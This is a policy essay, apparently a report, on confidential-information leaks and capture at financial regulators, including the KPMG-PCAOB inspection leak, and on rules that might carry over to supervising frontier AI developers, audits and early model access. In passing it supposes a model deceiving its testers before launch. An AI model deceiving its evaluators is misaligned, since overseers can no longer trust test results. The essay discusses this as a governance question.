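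Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its inspection plans for that year to a personal hard drive. He later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner at KPMG, told him in his first days there to remember who paid him. KPMG soon hired another inspector, Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was angry at missing a promotion, supplied the later lists. In March 2016, he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 clients.

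KPMG's options for using each list depended on when it arrived. Auditors had up to 45 days after signing a report to assemble the final files, which KPMG then locked.

| Year | What KPMG learned | State of the audits | What KPMG did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The planned inspections, their focus and the selection criteria | Files locked for all but two | Told partners why inspectors had picked their audits; apparently changed no files |
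| 2016 | 13 clients, mostly banks | Reports signed, files still open | Reviewed seven banks' files again and suggested revisions |
| 2017 | A preliminary list, then 47 companies and the focus for the banks | Audits still under way | Warned some partners and added staff to two audits; the leak came to light before files changed |

In 2016, KPMG staff hid the purpose of the extra review by telling colleagues that it was routine work on 35 banks. The review seems to have worked very well. Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans, but that year they made no general criticism of this work and singled out two of the reviewed audits for their quality. Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for inspections, worried that the deficiencies would return, and be hard to explain, if KPMG couldn't get the next list. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial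 Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2021) describes his part in the scheme.

After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the work on bad loans in six of them. If each of the seven reviewed audits had the same 60% chance of a deficiency, all seven would have passed only about once in 600 times (0.4⁷). The comparison is rough, because the PCAOB may not have picked the ten at random and KPMG was already giving the seven special attention, but it is unusually direct evidence of how much advance notice helped.

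KPMG also tried to use a competitor's inspection results. While KPMG was seeking the audit of a Spanish bank, Sweet gave a colleague the PCAOB's confidential comments on the shortcomings of another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The penalty also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), so the amount for the leak alone is unknown.

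The criminal cases collapsed because the fraud charges depended on the inspection plans being "property". A court had sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* reports. But in 2022, in a case about leaked plans for healthcare payments, a federal appeals court held that an agency's confidential regulatory information was not property. King & Spalding explains that prosecutors then conceded the point and asked to have the two men's cases sent back for dismissal. The convictions of Holder, Sweet, Whittle and a fourth colleague have also been overturned, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

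KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of signing a report. *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* (Haggerty, 2018) reports that in 2017 the PCAOB began requiring its senior staff to wait a year before joining firms they inspect, though a new chairman was already reviewing the change by January 2018.

### Supervisors who go easy on the firms they know

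An examiner who comes to see a bank's problems the way its managers do can favour the bank without leaking anything. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public.

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described a culture of deference to banks and fear of speaking up. In 2014, journalists published recordings made by Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs and later fired. On the recordings, her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit.

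Interviews and recordings from one regulator can't show how common capture is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) offers a better test by comparing federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule. The state supervisors gave better ratings. They seemed to put more weight on the local economy, and the paper found no support for the theory that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Supervisors can evidently be lenient without expecting personal gain. The comparison was possible only because two agencies rated the same banks, whereas only the PCAOB inspects KPMG for US regulators.

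That makes recent improvements at the four largest audit firms hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) calls them astonishing and asks whether the audits got better or the regulator got weaker. The SEC has replaced the PCAOB's leadership and cut its budget by nearly 10%, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Much of the evidence that would settle the question is secret. The law also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on KPMG. This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems but hides from investors how serious they were.

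### Trading by the regulator's own staff

Regulators' employees could also profit from what they know by trading shares. Rajgopal and White, in *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees*, studied trades by SEC staff from 2009 to 2011. A portfolio that bought what the staff bought and bet against what they sold would have beaten the market by about 4% a year, or 8.5% for US shares alone. The advantage came from the sales, because employees tended to sell before prices fell, including shortly before the SEC announced enforcement actions.

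Some of these sales were required, because SEC employees must sell their shares in a company before working on an investigation of it. The researchers couldn't separate required sales from opportunistic ones because they couldn't match trades to named employees and their assignments. But even a required sale spares the employee a loss that other shareholders suffer when the investigation becomes public. The SEC could avoid this by forbidding staff to own shares in individual companies, or by requiring employees to keep the shares they already own and assigning the case to someone else.

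### Which safeguards work before the damage

The employment bans would have stopped only part of each leak. A year's wait would have made Sweet's list of 2015 inspections useless to KPMG, although the PCAOB's selection criteria might still have been useful. The wait would not have stopped Gross or Wada, who were still working for the regulators when they helped their friends.

Limits on copying files would have made Sweet's theft harder, but software can't stop someone from reading 13 names over the phone. Restricting who could see the list would have been more effective. By March 2016, Wada was assigned to inspect a different audit firm, so he had no obvious need to know the PCAOB's plans for KPMG.

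KPMG's two-day lock instead makes a leaked list less useful. If it had been in place in 2016, KPMG would have had far less time to revise the seven banks' files, but it would have done little about the 2017 list, which arrived while the audits were still under way.

Fines, industry bans and prosecutions apply only after someone discovers a leak, and the threat of prison has weakened. Akin Gump's *Blaszczak II* notes that the 2022 ruling also covered the conversion of government property, and Bansal and Gross had pleaded guilty under the law on theft of government property. Prosecutors in New York might still charge someone who takes actual documents, but a leak by phone now looks much harder to prosecute. Without a conviction, regulators have to bring their own cases, and the Fed's case against Jiampietro took almost six years.

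People at the firms, not the regulators, discovered both leaks. At Goldman, a partner recognised confidential material in an email from Bansal and told the compliance department. At KPMG, a partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about an inspection. Nobody knows how many other leaks reached firms where everyone kept quiet. After the KPMG leak, the PCAOB chose a few extra audits once the firm had locked its files, and checked whether they turned out much worse than the ones on the original list. It could do this routinely to look for other leaks.

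## Which financial rules carry over to AI models

Financial regulators publish some secrets after a delay and never publish others. How quickly a frontier developer's secrets lose their value largely determines which treatment suits them.

### What a delay protects

A dealer that has bought $25 million of bonds needs secrecy until it has resold them, which may take hours or days. An AI developer needs to keep a training method secret for longer, because a rival that learns the method can use it in its next model.

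Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score and has counted how long each new model kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. These figures are only a rough measure of one company's lead over another, because they include cases where a company overtook its own model, as OpenAI's o1 did with o1-mini. Epoch AI also counts any gain in the score, even one within the margin of error.

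The time rivals take to catch up is closer to what a developer worries about. From January to late May 2026, the best models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is six months if an open model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best models.

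A training secret may therefore lose much of its value within six months to a year. This is a guess, because these lags arose while developers were hiding their methods, and a rival given the method might catch up sooner. Even a rival that has already caught up might want to know how the leader did it more cheaply. Still, FINRA's six-to-nine-month wait before publishing full trade sizes would suit training methods rather well.

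Stolen weights are different because a copy works as well after ten years as on the first day. Its commercial value falls when better models appear, but it would be just as useful to someone who wanted help making a nerve agent. For weights, the permanent secrecy of bank examinations is a better precedent than deferred publication. Flaws in a model's safeguards fall in between, since they stay dangerous until the developer repairs them. A fixed delay could be too short or too long, so publication should follow the repair, as it did for many of the software flaws Anthropic found with Mythos.

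### Why masking needs a crowd

FINRA can hide the pension fund's sale behind the label "5MM+" because there are thousands of other large trades. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), there are roughly five frontier laboratories. If a regulator reported that an unnamed developer's model had deceived its testers the week before launch, anyone who followed the industry could identify the developer.

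When few developers report, a published average can also reveal information about one of them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to tell the government how far they have automated their own research, and the government would publish a yearly aggregate. Suppose six developers report the share of their computing power devoted to autonomous research. If one goes from 20% to 50% and the others stay the same, the published average rises by 5 percentage points. A rival that knows its own figure hasn't changed, and has a good idea who has been building automated systems, can largely infer which developer's share rose and by how much. Among 1,000 developers, the same change would raise the average by 0.03 percentage points.

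FINRA's caps on published trade sizes carry over better because they withhold an exact number and don't depend on anonymity. A regulator could announce that a named model had exceeded the danger threshold for cyberattacks without publishing its score or the test questions. This would give customers the information they most need while revealing little to rivals about how the developer built the model.

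### Equal and unequal waits

Suppose developer A has a model ready on day 0 and developer B has a comparable one ready on day 49, matching Epoch AI's median gap of seven weeks. A government review delays a release by 30 days, the longest that Trump's executive order allows.

| Case | A releases | B releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | Day 0 | Day 49 | A leads by 49 days |
| Both wait 30 days | Day 30 | Day 79 | A leads by 49 days |
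| Only A waits | Day 30 | Day 49 | A leads by 19 days |
| Only A waits, and B is ready on day 20 | Day 30 | Day 20 | B leads by 10 days |

The general rule is simple:

A's lead = days between the two models being ready + B's wait − A's wait

If A and B wait different lengths of time for review, whichever waits less gains on the other. Under a voluntary programme, B can cut A's lead by 30 days by declining to take part. Officials can also shorten the lead unintentionally by reviewing B faster. If A's review took the full 30 days and B's took 10, A's lead would shrink to 29 days.

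A deadline can also make some reviews less thorough than others. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, a developer could release its model if government testers ran out of time. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when testers were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. An extension would make the reviews equally thorough, but developers would again wait for different lengths of time. Only having enough testers would solve both problems.

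The example leaves out the cost of waiting. If A's model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day review postpones $300 million of revenue, some of which A may never recover. A start-up with little cash would find this harder than a large company with other products to sell. Longer evaluations also take up employees' time, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But the delays won't necessarily accumulate across models, because A can keep developing the next model during each review and may use the finished one to help develop it.

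It also leaves out companies beyond the regulator's reach. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four. A 30-day wait would cut the average lead to about six months and the smallest to about three, so it would not by itself have let a Chinese developer overtake the American leader. But a foreign company could still win customers who are tired of waiting, even if its model is weaker.

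### How far the comparison with finance holds

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, wants a private body to write and enforce rules for AI developers under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for brokers. Google and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for something similar in the summer of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version of the idea. Thomas argues that such a body could write technical rules faster than an agency and pay engineers about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

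Developers might run the body for their own benefit. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and let the supervising agency write a rule if the body failed to. He also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. This is plausible when a rule hurts one company more than another, but less so when every member would prefer a weaker rule. Half a dozen developers could also coordinate more easily than FINRA's thousands of members.

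*Who Can Say No?* (2026) bases its comparison on banks and proposes starting with a contract instead of a law. In the years before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks supervised one another by contract. Their clearing house inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published the results, and suspended or expelled any that failed the inspection. This precedent is encouraging for the agreements that let evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI. But an expelled bank lost its place in the system that banks used to settle payments with one another, while a developer that ends a voluntary audit loses some reputation but keeps its customers.

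Bank supervision also fails, and the collapse of Credit Suisse shows that access is not enough to prevent it. *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges that the Swiss regulator FINMA had voiced concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, examines supervision after three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened in the spring of 2023.

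A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI model. An AI supervisor would therefore have to rely more on judgement, and could more easily treat two developers differently without anyone being able to prove it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, still thinks supervision may be the best way to manage the risks while allowing innovation. A longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors sometimes have limited accountability but argues that they often do the job well.

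### Seven candidate rules

Access can favour particular developers, early recipients or auditors. The table shows how seven rules would probably affect each kind of favouritism. The entries are judgements, because nobody has tried these rules on frontier developers and compared the results.

| Rule | Favouring developers | Favouring early recipients | Favouring auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access duties above a threshold | Reduces it, if the threshold is fair | Little effect | Little effect |
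| Simultaneous release to eligible partners | Little effect | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Limits on how early recipients use a model | Reduces it where a recipient also builds models | Reduces it | Little effect |
| A third party assigns auditors | Reduces it | Little effect | Reduces it, if the third party is impartial |
| Pooled fees | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces it, if developers don't choose the auditor |
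| Cooling-off periods | Reduces it | Little effect | Could increase it, if few auditors can comply |
| Full findings to the regulator, public report later | Reduces it | Could increase it, if insiders act on the findings | Reduces it |

### Equal duties above a threshold

If every developer above a certain capability threshold had to give the same access, a careless company could no longer save time and money by refusing. But Khan warns that audits could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier, and established companies would want a say in setting the threshold because it could hold back new competitors. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor set it and have the industry body only advise.

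The months a deeper audit takes may hurt a new company more than the cost, which is probably not the main obstacle. ARI would cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deeper audit costs $1 million or more, or about 1% of that spending.

A more serious problem, as De Mooy noted, is that efficient models can fall below a computing-power threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth of ARI's threshold, yet it scores almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5. Both ARI and Thomas would start with computing power and switch to a capability test later. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead regulate large developers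 as companies, whatever model they are training. That would stop a large company from avoiding regulation by designing a model just below the threshold, but a small company with a very capable model might not be covered. Until capability tests are good enough, a regulator could use the computing threshold and add particular models that it has reason to worry about.

### Rules for early recipients

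Simultaneous release would apply the principle behind Regulation FD to models. If Anthropic gave Mythos to one large bank, it would have to offer the model on the same day to every other large bank that met the same published security requirements.

Waiting for everyone could leave dangerous software unrepaired. If the first Mythos partners had waited for the 150 organisations that joined on 2 June, they would have lost the eight weeks in which they found thousands of serious flaws. The rule should therefore apply only among competitors. Banks could start in April and power companies in June, since they don't compete with each other. A bank that wasn't ready in April would be responsible for its own delay, provided it had known the requirements early enough. Someone would also need to check when each bank's access actually started working, because the New York Stock Exchange's customers got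 prices early despite a rule against it.

Limits on use would let partners use an early model to repair their software but not to gain a commercial advantage. They matter most when a partner also competes with the developer, as Google does with Anthropic. Such limits are hard to apply because one action can serve both purposes, as when a bond dealer sells during a delay. A security company that uses Mythos to protect a hospital also learns how to build a better product, and a contract cannot make its engineers forget what they learned.

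A contract can still forbid actions that others can observe. Early recipients could agree not to launch a product built on the model until their competitors can use the model too, and not to train a rival model on its outputs. The developer has an advantage over a financial regulator because recipients leave records when they use the model on the developer's servers or a cloud company's. The AI regulator should also be able to inspect those records, since a developer may be reluctant to accuse a large customer.

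### Rules for auditors

ARI would take the choice of auditor away from developers in stages. At first, the government would examine every developer. If enough good private auditors emerged, each developer would have two examinations, one by the government and one by an accredited auditor it chose. Eventually, the government would assign a second private auditor instead of doing most of the examining itself. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review.

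If the government assigned auditors, a company would find it harder to reward an agreeable auditor, but the government could use the assignments to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic, which has been fighting the Defense Department in court, might reasonably distrust an auditor picked by the administration. Drawing names at random from an accredited list would remove most of the government's discretion. ARI's paired examinations would also help, as paired ratings did in the comparison of state and federal bank supervisors.

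Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary, since there are only about five laboratories and government staff could inspect them without depending on the companies for fees. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed. A body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Khan's approach seems simpler for now, but if the government were the only examiner, it could be lenient for years without anyone having a second result to compare.

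Under ARI's plan, developers would pay audit fees into a pooled fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. Pooling achieves little while the developer chooses the auditor, as it would in ARI's second stage, because an auditor that wants more work still has to please the developer. Pooling makes sense when auditors are also assigned to developers. ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one developer, adjusting the cap to the size of the market.

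Thomas would fund his industry body through a charge on companies that provide computing power. These companies would pass the charge on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. It seems unfair that a university renting computers for climate research would then help pay for inspecting chatbots. Thomas replies that everyone who uses the infrastructure, including foreign developers and users of open models, should contribute to safety, and that the law should limit the charge to a fixed range.

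Cooling-off periods address the secrets that auditors and examiners remember when they change jobs. Brundage and colleagues want them both for people who move from a developer to an auditor and for those who go back. The American law on senior bank examiners restricts only moves to a bank they examined. An AI rule would also need to cover moves to rival developers, where an examiner's knowledge of training methods would be most valuable. A one-year wait would be twice the longer of Epoch AI's two estimates of how far open models lag, so most of that knowledge would be considerably out of date.

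A one-year cooling-off period would shrink the pool of auditors. Khan notes that credible evaluators need people who have worked at frontier laboratories, and few of them will accept a job that keeps them out of the industry for a year afterwards. Paying them during the wait would help, but at Thomas's benchmark that would cost about $1 million a person. A regulator could save money by applying the full year only to people who saw training methods or weights, and a shorter wait to those who only read safety policies.

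### Full findings now, public details later

A developer that edits its own audit report is strongly tempted to remove embarrassing passages. Khan calls the usual grounds for redaction, such as security and trade secrets, "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends filing a complete copy with a regulator and having someone other than the developer settle disputes about redactions. If these requirements had applied to METR's study of Anthropic, a regulator could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed.

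ARI would also require regular reports on automated research, on a schedule borrowed from the SEC's rules for listed companies. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. Most of the contents would stay confidential, but developers would have to publish summaries of the parts about safety, evaluation and human oversight.

Under either arrangement, officials might know of a danger while customers kept using the model. Those officials could fail to act, as FINMA did, or sell their shares in the developer before the news came out. To limit the harm, the regulator could publish the auditor's main conclusion immediately and delay only the details, much as FINRA publishes a bond's price before the full size of the trade. It could also forbid anyone who reads the full reports from owning shares in AI companies.

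The details also need a release date. ARI would protect trade secrets in these filings from freedom-of-information requests and sets no date for publishing them, so outsiders might never learn whether the regulator had treated two developers alike. Evidence about training methods could become public after a year unless the developer showed the regulator, which would already have read the evidence, that a particular passage was still sensitive.
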